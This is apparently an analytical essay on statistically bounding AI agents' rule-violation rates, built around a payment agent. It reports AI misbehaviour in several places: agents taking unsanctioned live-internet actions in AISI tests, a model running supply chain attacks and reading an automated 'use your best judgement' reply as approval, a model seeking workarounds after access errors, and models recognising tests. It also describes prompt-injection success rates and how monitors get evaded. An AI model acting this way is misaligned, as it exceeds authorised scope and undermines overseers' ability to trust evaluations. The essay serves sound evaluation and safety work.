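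In AEGIS, each job starts with a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools, running time and data volumes it may use. A monitor in each machine's operating system records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts programs. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and checks for agents passing data to each other through shared files. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its file access, suspend it or end it.

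On one 256-core machine, Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each: hostile text in a shared file, hostile text in temporary storage, a compromised tool, and agents cooperating to leak data. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks, with a median delay of about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In a separate simulation, conventional leak prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. Six harmless workflows with 42 actions triggered no alerts.

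Twelve scripted attacks are weak evidence, especially as detection in the simulation depended closely on matching each attack with a specialised check. Removing any one of four checks let one attack through. One of those four, a list of known injection patterns, is off by default in AEGIS.

The design is also poorly suited to payments. Money can leave the company within half a second. A payment to a regular supplier without an approved invoice would use a permitted tool and network address, so a profile covering only files, tools and connections would not catch it.

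### Hosted models, memory and sub-agents

If the payment company used a hosted model, it could record the version name but could not hash the model file. Its own release history would not be enough either. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance changed even when no release was recorded. It also found that changes in reviewers hid a real improvement, so a company tracking performance has to keep its grading consistent.

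Zhou proposes replaying recorded inputs and flagging answers that differ by more than a declared threshold. If n checks in a row pass, the share of answers that would fail is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 checks and α at 0.05, this limit is about 3%. The method would detect a replacement of the whole model but could easily miss an update that causes errors in one payment in a thousand. It also works better for some models than others, as the nine in the study differed 5.8-fold in how repeatable they were. A company using a hosted model should therefore ask for a fixed version, rerun a standard set of tasks regularly, and let its grants expire even when nothing seems to have changed.

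Memory that grows between tasks can change the violation rate, because it affects which actions the agent chooses. In *HarnessSafe*, attacks that persisted in the agent's stored material succeeded 25.8% of the time, and at most 2.5% when the testers removed any one critical step. Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the hash, however, on the grounds that tools determine which actions are possible and context only determines which ones the agent chooses. That makes sense for a certificate, which would otherwise become invalid after every conversation.

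The payment agent avoids this by starting every task with an empty memory. If it needed notes on suppliers, the company could freeze a reviewed copy and hash it like the instructions. An agent that has to write its own notes is harder to assess. Testers would have to run it with memories of the size and kind that build up in real use, and the record would have to include who can write to the memory and how large it may grow.

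An agent may create sub-agents during a run to handle parts of a task, so they may not exist yet when the assessment takes place. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that rights narrow with each delegation, that organisations limit the number of levels of delegation, and that revoking an agent's rights also revokes those it passed on. Zhou uses certificates to enforce similar limits. A sub-agent may use only models that its parent may use, and each level may delegate less than the one above it.

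These limits control a sub-agent's rights, but the parent model usually writes the sub-agent's instructions during the run, so nobody can approve their hash in advance. The check in Nguyen and Husain's simulation also ran only when a request first arrived and skipped any agent the request reached later. The payment company allows no sub-agents. A company that needs them can approve a fixed set of models and tools for them, test the parent with sub-agents switched on, and count a wrong payment by any sub-agent as a violation in the parent's run.

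## Count rule violations over repeated runs and put a bound on the rate

With a fixed configuration and a clear definition of a violation, the payment company can count violations over many runs of its agent. It wants fewer than one violation in a thousand runs. Suppose it runs the agent 300 times and finds none. An agent with a violation rate of exactly one in a thousand would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. The company therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which estimates how high the rate could be despite the clean result.

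### The test procedure

For the payment agent, a test could go like this:

1. The company writes down the rule, the configuration, the number of runs and the highest violation rate it will accept.
2. Testers draw scenarios at random from the agent's real work. A scenario is one starting situation, here a supplier's email together with the ledger as it stood when the email arrived.
3. They run the agent on each scenario in a copy of the company's systems that sends no real money, and reset everything between runs.
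4. A judge, which may be a person or a program, checks each run against the rule.
5. Testers count the runs with at least one violation and compute the bound.

Random sampling makes the test resemble ordinary work, but it leaves rare cases almost untested. If 2% of supplier emails ask to change a bank account, 300 random emails will include about six of them. Six clean runs show only that the violation rate on such emails is probably below 39%. Because these emails are an obvious route to a wrong payment, the company should test a larger, separate sample of them and report that result on its own. Any overall violation rate should still weight them at 2%, their share of supplier emails.

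The judge for the payment rule can be a short program that compares each payment with the ledger and the approvals. A rule about purpose or honesty needs a person or another model to read the whole run, and either may miss violations. If the judge finds 80% of violations, a 1% bound on the rate of detected violations becomes a 1.25% bound on the actual rate. Testers can estimate the share of violations the judge misses by planting known violations among the runs.

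### What 300 clean runs show

If the agent's violation rate is p and the runs are independent, each run has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs this gives 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

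| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one contains a violation | Time the payment agent takes to do as many real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |

The formula is the zero-violation case of an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With x violations in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing x or fewer is 5%:

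Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to x

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs contain a violation. A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and a second raises it to 2.1%.

The 95% means that if many companies tested many agents this way, at most 5% of the bounds would be below the true rate. This doesn't show that this agent has a 95% chance of being under 1%, because that conclusion also requires an estimate, made before the test, of how often such agents usually break the rules.

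Some publications use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and so replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. For 300 runs without a violation, the upper limit is then 1.2%. The one-sided bound is enough for an access decision, which depends on how high the violation rate could be, but one-sided and two-sided figures aren't directly comparable.

A test that allows no violations will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit the company set, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 runs. If the company plans about 4,740 runs and accepts up to one violation, a pass supports the same bound of 1 in 1,000, and this agent has a 92% chance of passing. The company has to choose that plan in advance, because it can't extend a failed test of 3,000 runs and keep the same guarantee.

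Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose the company finds a violation, edits the instructions, and tests again until a version completes 300 runs without a violation. If none of the edits helps and every version has a true violation rate of 1%, each version has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass. Testers who want to stop early need a method designed for it. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A stable estimate may not be a valid bound, so a company that uses such a tool for access decisions should check what its stopping rule guarantees.

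### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

The company's 300 runs might consist of 30 emails with ten runs each. If an email confuses the agent once, it will probably do so again, so ten runs of one email carry less information than single runs of ten emails. The usual correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The correlation is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if each scenario's runs are either all clean or all violations. With ten runs per email and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, so the bound is 5.3% instead of 1%.

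The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers can't check it after a test with no violations, because they estimate the correlation from how violations cluster. It is safer to count only the 30 scenarios, which gives a bound of 9.5%. If the 30 emails are independent draws, this bound holds whatever the correlation is, because the average violation rate cannot exceed the share of scenarios that produce at least one violation in ten runs.

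Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment whenever a supplier asks to split one invoice between two accounts, and one email in twenty makes this request. The true violation rate is 5%, or 50 wrong payments a day. A random sample of 30 emails has a 21% chance of including no such request, in which case all 300 runs may be clean. If the company treats the runs as independent, it will report a bound of 1%. Testing 300 different emails once each would take the same number of runs and almost certainly expose the fault.

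In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in their procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent. They do not count repeated runs of one task as new cases, and they analyse cases together if they share a patient, customer or account. For the payment company, 50 emails from one supplier who always uses the same invoice template may provide little more evidence than one email.

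Repetition is still useful for measuring consistency. τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The 15.5% of bug-fixing tasks that DeepSWE-preview solved in all five attempts is a pass^5 score. If testers run one email ten times and nine runs are clean, half of the possible sets of five runs leave out the bad one, so the estimated pass^5 for that email is 50%.

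Agents with the same average violation rate can differ in consistency. Suppose one agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs on every email, while another always breaks it on one email in ten and never on the rest. Both average 10%, but the first has a pass^8 of only 43% and the second has 90%. Both would make about 100 wrong payments a day, so the second agent isn't safer overall. The second agent's faults are easier for an engineer to find and for the company to route to a clerk. They are also easier to exploit, because a fraudster who finds an email that works can send it again.

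So the company needs the average rate, with its bound, to estimate how many violations to expect in ordinary work, and pass^k to help it decide what to do about them.

### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Companies often have people check some of an agent's work, so what matters is the violation rate for the agent and its reviewers together. Chatrath and colleagues measure the two as one system. In their main test, an agent audits hospital records, deciding, for example, whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence in each answer, and the system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician.

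If the system accepts a share c of cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, overall reliability is ca + (1 − c)h. The same formula gives the overall violation rate when a and h are violation rates instead. Suppose the payment agent handles 80% of payments alone and 1 in 2,000 of those breaks the rule, while a clerk checks the other 20% and lets through 1 bad payment per 1,000. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.001, or 6 in 10,000.

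Testers choose the threshold using one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases they have not yet used. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability, not just its measured score, reaches the target. If the system fails, its developers may change the threshold, but they must then test it on fresh cases. This prevents them from retrying on the same cases until a bad version passes by luck.

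The test covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, apparently because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

These numbers fall far short of what a payment control needs. A target of 76% is low, and a wrong audit verdict is not a rule violation. The sample is also too small for rare events, since even a perfect record on all 750 cases would only bound the error rate at 0.4%. The case study also assumes a level of reviewer performance. Chatrath and colleagues make that assumption checkable by calculating the worst reviewer performance at which the system would still qualify. A company could test its own clerks against that threshold by planting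 errors among the cases it sends them.

### Proving that violations are possible

An upper bound on the violation rate can support granting access, while a lower bound can support refusing it, because violations happen at least that often. After a test with no violations, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to raise it when the prompt is fixed.

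The method treats the model's possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model gives the probability of each branch, so the probability of a whole response is the product along its path. A program searches the tree for harmful responses, guided by a pattern in the model's internal activations that tends to accompany harmful text, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The search may miss some, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. This bound is certain, rather than holding with 95% confidence, provided that the judge labels the responses correctly.

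Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on small open models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.8, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, which gave a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million, so a harmful response is possible, but the upper and lower limits are still about 80,000-fold apart. For Phi-4, the upper limit was mostly about 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen responses.

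The result depends on the judge, as in any other test. One experiment used a list of three network tools as its judge and labelled a response harmful if it named any of them, even when the response also warned that hacking is illegal. The bound was valid for the rate of responses that named a listed tool, but many people would have counted harmful responses differently.

The payment company could use such a method to look for emails on which its model can produce a wrong payment, however rarely. The search requires token probabilities and activations, which the company has because it runs an open-weight model. Customers of hosted models usually don't have access to both. The method handles one prompt at a time and has not been extended to agents whose tools add new text during the run. It also can't show that violations are rare enough to accept.

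### Errors across several steps

Sometimes nobody can test whole runs because different companies build and test the parts. Suppose one component identifies the supplier, another checks the amount and a third looks for an earlier payment, and each errs in at most 1 case in 1,000. By the union bound, the probability that at least one errs is no more than the sum of the three rates, 3 in 1,000, whether or not their errors are related. The payment agent can take up to 30 steps, so the same error rate per step would give a bound of 3% for the whole run.

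The true total may be lower because a confusing invoice can make all three components fail at once. If they always fail on the same invoices, the total is 1 in 1,000. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Zhenpeng Li, 2026) proves that subtracting the overlap between each pair of components from the sum can give too low a figure when there are three or more components. In this case, it would subtract 1 in 1,000 three times from 3 in 1,000, leaving zero.

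Li tested six open models on two data sets, using a two-step chain in which a model first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. Each step produced a set of possible labels, and it was an error if the set omitted the right one. The target was for both sets to contain the right label at least 90% of the time, and on average they did so 92.7% of the time. Auditing failures of the whole chain directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the audit sample was large enough, but a worse bound when the sample was small. Combining separate certificates for the two steps with a limit on their overlap gained only 0.6%.

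The overlap is easy to misjudge. When the first step's answer determined which labels the second could choose from, errors in the two steps appeared almost perfectly correlated. Without that artefact, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.78 depending on the task. A company that relies on overlap to lower its estimate should first check that the overlap isn't a by-product of how it labels errors.

Li's experiments involved labels rather than payments, and they did not test the results for three or more steps on a real chain. The arithmetic still gives the payment company a good reason to test whole runs if it can. To show a total rate below 1 in 1,000 from separate tests of three components, it would have to show that each component errs less than once in 3,000 cases. It would also need a stricter confidence level for each component, so that all three bounds hold together 95% of the time. That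 takes about 12,300 clean tests of each component, compared with 3,000 clean runs of the whole agent.

### Two real counts

In August 2026, AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, published a count that shows how far real tests can depart from these assumptions. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, but the violation rate is the share of runs with at least one violation, so it is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%.

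For counts above zero, testers often use the Wilson interval, which contains every rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors. For 10 out of 122, it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, so the interval doesn't summarise its results as fairly as it would 122 independent runs of one agent on one kind of task.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Wilson interval |
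|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The pooled figure of 8.2% depends on how many times AISI ran each model, so it does not estimate the rate for any one of them. With twice as many runs of Mythos 5, it would have been higher. The other five models share a row only because AISI did not give their separate run counts, and their interval has the same weakness.

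The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so a violation in one run could make another more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, so part of the rule was unwritten. AISI examined these runs closely because its security monitoring had raised an alert, so they probably show a higher violation rate than runs chosen at random from all its evaluations.

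The incident shows that these agents can take such actions, and one run would have been enough to show that. But a company can't use the 8.2% to predict how often an agent will take them in its own systems.

AISI followed up in September with a test built to measure this behaviour in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, meaning an attack on software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

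GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed attacks. According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

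Help Net Security gives the percentages without the number of runs, which strongly affects the uncertainty. If AISI had run each model 48 times, the Wilson interval for 29.2% would be about 18% to 43%. With 480 runs, it would be 25% to 33%. No attacks in 48 runs of GPT-5.5 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, close to the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wants to use a published violation rate should ask how many runs and scenarios it is based on.

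OpenAI ranks the two newer models the other way round. In its test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, OpenAI also recorded about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra. These results do not necessarily contradict AISI's, because the tasks, instructions and scoring were different. But a "scope violation rate" for GPT-6 Astra from either test cannot be applied to another job.

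### Why testing cannot prove very low rates

The table of clean runs shows how quickly testing becomes impractical, a problem engineers faced long before language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing alone could not prove flight-control software safe enough for passenger aircraft. The usual requirement was no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

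Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program side by side. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But proving that independence at such low rates takes as much testing as proving the low failure rate directly. The same objection applies to a second agent that approves the first agent's payments.

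Littlewood and Strigini described the limit in another way. If a system has worked for some time without failing, and nobody had reason to trust it beforehand, it has only about an even chance of working for the same length of time again. For the payment agent, 3,000 clean test runs correspond to three days of work, so on that evidence alone it has about an even chance of getting through its next three days without a violation. Other evidence, such as a good record for similar agents, can improve the odds, but the company then has to defend that evidence because its confidence partly depends on it.

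A company can test agents faster than aircraft because it can run thousands of copies at once, but the cost depends on the task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in AISI's September test, took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million. Handling a supplier's email is far cheaper, so the payment company's problem would be finding the three million different, realistic emails needed for a bound of one in a million. It would also need a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the agent.

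Researchers have tried to avoid these numbers by estimating rare events indirectly, for example by sampling from unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. Nazeri and colleagues point out that such methods give estimates without a guarantee. These estimates may help a company decide where to look for faults, but they can't support an access policy that requires a guaranteed bound.

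For the most serious violations, a reference monitor is better than more tests. If the payment service refuses any payment without a matching approval, the company only has to show that a short, conventional program works, which is much easier than showing that the agent follows the rule. Testing the agent is still useful for rules that no such program can check, and for finding out how often the program will have to block the agent.

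### When access can depend on a bound

The payment company receives enough email to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. It could draw 3,000 emails from the past six months and run the agent once on each. Before it grants access on the strength of a clean result, it should be able to show that:

- the agent asking for access has the same signed configuration as the agent in the test
- the emails cover the suppliers and kinds of task that the grant will allow, and engineers did not use them to write the instructions
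- the company chose the number of runs and the acceptable rate before it saw any results
- the calculation allows for emails that are likely to share a fault
- the judge catches nearly all planted violations.

The policy should compare the upper bound, not the rate in the test, with the acceptable rate. Two violations in 3,000 runs is a rate of 0.07%, which is below the acceptable 0.1%, but the upper bound is 0.21%, so the agent fails. The company can correct the fault and test again with emails it has not used before.

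An agent that passes could still make almost one wrong payment a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each one could cost and how soon somebody would notice. The bound also applies only to email like the email in the test, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who studies the agent and keeps rewriting a message until it works.

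## Correct the measured rate for attackers and for conditions the test did not cover

The payment agent's bound of 1 in 1,000 is an average over ordinary supplier email, so one email in a thousand could cause a wrong payment every time the agent reads it. A fraudster who works out what those emails have in common can send only emails like them, and the violation rate on the fraudster's emails is then 100%.

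The average can also hide attacks because they are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds. Attacks then add only 1 in 10,000 to the overall violation rate, too little for a test of 3,000 emails to detect. But the company would still pay a fraudster up to $10,000 about every ten days, and more often if the fraudster sent more emails.

### What repetition does to a small chance

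If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 9.6% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. Keeping the total over 100 attempts to 1% requires a chance per attempt of about 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean runs to demonstrate.

Real attacks rarely follow this curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

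The likely reason is that some attacks never work on some targets. Suppose half of all attacks have a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the other half never work. The average chance of success is 1% for a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the average chance of at least one success is 43%, while the formula gives 63%, and it can never exceed 50% however many attempts are made. The formula always overstates the chance of success over repeated attempts when each attack's chance is fixed but the chances differ between attacks.

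Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. From the 17.8% rate, the formula would predict near-certain success after about 25 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

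The formula can also understate the danger because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A fraudster whose first email fails can change the wording, the pretext or the sender's name, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. A company therefore can't calculate a hundred-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate and has to measure it with attackers who are free to adapt.

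### The January 2025 hijacking test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then named the US AI Safety Institute, measured both effects in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and mentions no safeguards beyond the model itself. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools for email, banking and travel. In each scenario, an agent had a legitimate task and came across instructions to do something harmful.

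Testers from CAISI and AISI wrote new attacks using a random subset of the tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks were written for one simulated workplace but also worked in the other three, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five harmful actions, trying each one 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The five actions ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average did not show that running a malicious script was both common and serious. The payment company should therefore report wrong payments separately from less serious violations.

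These percentages are out of date because the model dates from October 2024. Newer models resist far more attacks, but testers still need to write attacks for the specific system they are testing and try them on fresh tasks.

### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. The original tests had generally used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search as well as human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They could spend a great deal of effort on each target, so their results don't estimate how often a single malicious email would succeed.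 But they show that a defence's score against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who studies it.

Developers now train automated attackers. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red against a range of models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections (those hidden in outside material) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests. But a model trained against one attacker may do worse against another, so results from outside testers are more useful to a company.

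People still find attacks too. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that all 13 models were hijacked at least once. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 61 of 11,969 attempts (0.5%) succeeded. That is about a tenth of the single-attempt rate on the benchmark of strong attacks, probably because the competition figure includes the failed attempts participants made while looking for an attack that worked. A fraudster who copies a proven attack starts with a success rate much closer to the benchmark's.

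### Success rates for recent models

Developers have begun to publish success rates by number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a tracker that Gray Swan launched later to compare models independently. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 against Shade, Gray Swan's software for adaptive attacks.

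| Model | Attacker | Safeguards | Attempts | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Shade, adapting to the model | Off | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Shade, adapting to the model | On | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 1, then 15 | 0.5%, then 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
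| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks | Not given | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks | On | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

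Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

These rates are not precise enough to rank models closely. GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates, 20.0% and 27.0%, even though both come from Gray Swan attacks with 15 attempts. The set of attacks or the model's settings may have differed. The rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 therefore don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is about four times as easy to hijack.

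Tests also differ in what they count as an "attempt". CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times, while the tracker's figures cover 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Repeating one attack mostly exploits random sampling. Trying different attacks also exploits gaps in what the model has learned to resist, and is closer to what a determined fraudster would do.

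The tracker is especially relevant to the payment company because its agent runs on an open-weight model, and Gray Swan found such models generally more vulnerable than closed ones. The company may have to accept weaker resistance to injection or add safeguards itself.

A result of 0% needs an upper bound as well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. If those scenarios were drawn at random from the ones an attacker might create, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be 2.3%. An attacker doesn't draw at random, so even that figure may be too low.

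### New tasks, new tools and longer runs

Ordinary use can differ from the test even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the bound from the test is b, and a share u of real tasks are unlike anything in it. Nothing is known about the violation rate on those tasks, so the bound for all tasks is:

(1 − u)b + u

With b at 0.1% and u at 1%, the bound is 1.1%. The unfamiliar 1% of the work accounts for nearly all of it, and more tests on familiar email won't reduce that part.

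The company can do better when it has tested each kind of task and only the mix changes. For example, it might test 6,000 routine emails and 600 requests to change a bank account, and find that every run is clean. At 97.5% confidence for each kind, so that both bounds hold at least 95% of the time, the upper bounds are 0.061% for routine emails and 0.61% for account changes. If 2% of real emails ask for an account change, the combined bound is 0.073%. If that share rises to 20%, perhaps because a large bank closes, the combined bound rises to 0.17% and the agent no longer meets the company's limit of 0.1%. The company can find this out by counting incoming emails of each kind, without running a new test.

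Good behaviour on one task may not carry over to a similar one. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated offices where something had just blocked its way, without the usual outer safeguards. Astra never tried to get round the decision when a second model had rejected its command, but when it met a warning or an access error from the environment, it looked for another way to do the task in 19% of runs. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a company that had tested only rejected commands would not have seen this behaviour.

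New tools can make new violations possible. CAISI gave its agent a command line and added attacks that told it to download and run a program, and these often worked. A test of the agent without a command line could not have revealed these violations. If the payment company adds a tool for editing supplier records, its 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence of how often the agent will edit those records wrongly.

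Instructions can have a large effect too. In AISI's supply chain test, GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In another set of deliberately difficult office tasks, Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time, and 4.3% when its instructions listed the actions that needed the user's approval. The payment company can't use these figures for its own agent, so it should test that agent with the exact instructions it will use.

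Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to break a rule. By the union bound, if each of ten stretches has a violation rate of at most 0.1%, the rate for the whole run could be as high as 1%. Later stretches may also be worse than the first, because errors and outside text build up in the agent's context. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the tests still have limits.

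Developers can also build tests from past work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent and removed the last turn from each conversation. GPT-6 Astra then produced a new last turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Allowing only for sampling error, the upper bound is about 0.08%. But OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about its internal use, since outside customers give the agent different work. The test also covered only one turn per task, so 0.063% isn't the violation rate for whole runs.

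### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulation was fairly realistic by another measure. A judge model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

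The more artificial a test is, the more often models recognise it as a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran Astra in six environments designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples at the maximum reasoning-effort setting and in 41.1% at the next setting down. Given this awareness and a testing period of three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

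Suppose the payment company finds no violations in 3,000 runs, but the agent's reasoning mentions a test in 50.6% of them. If the company discards those runs, 1,482 remain and the upper bound on the violation rate doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%. If only 9.6% of runs mentioned a test, the bound would rise to 0.11%. Discarding runs is reasonable if the remaining ones resemble real work. They may not, because the emails that look like tests are probably the odd ones, and the company most needs evidence about how the agent handles those.

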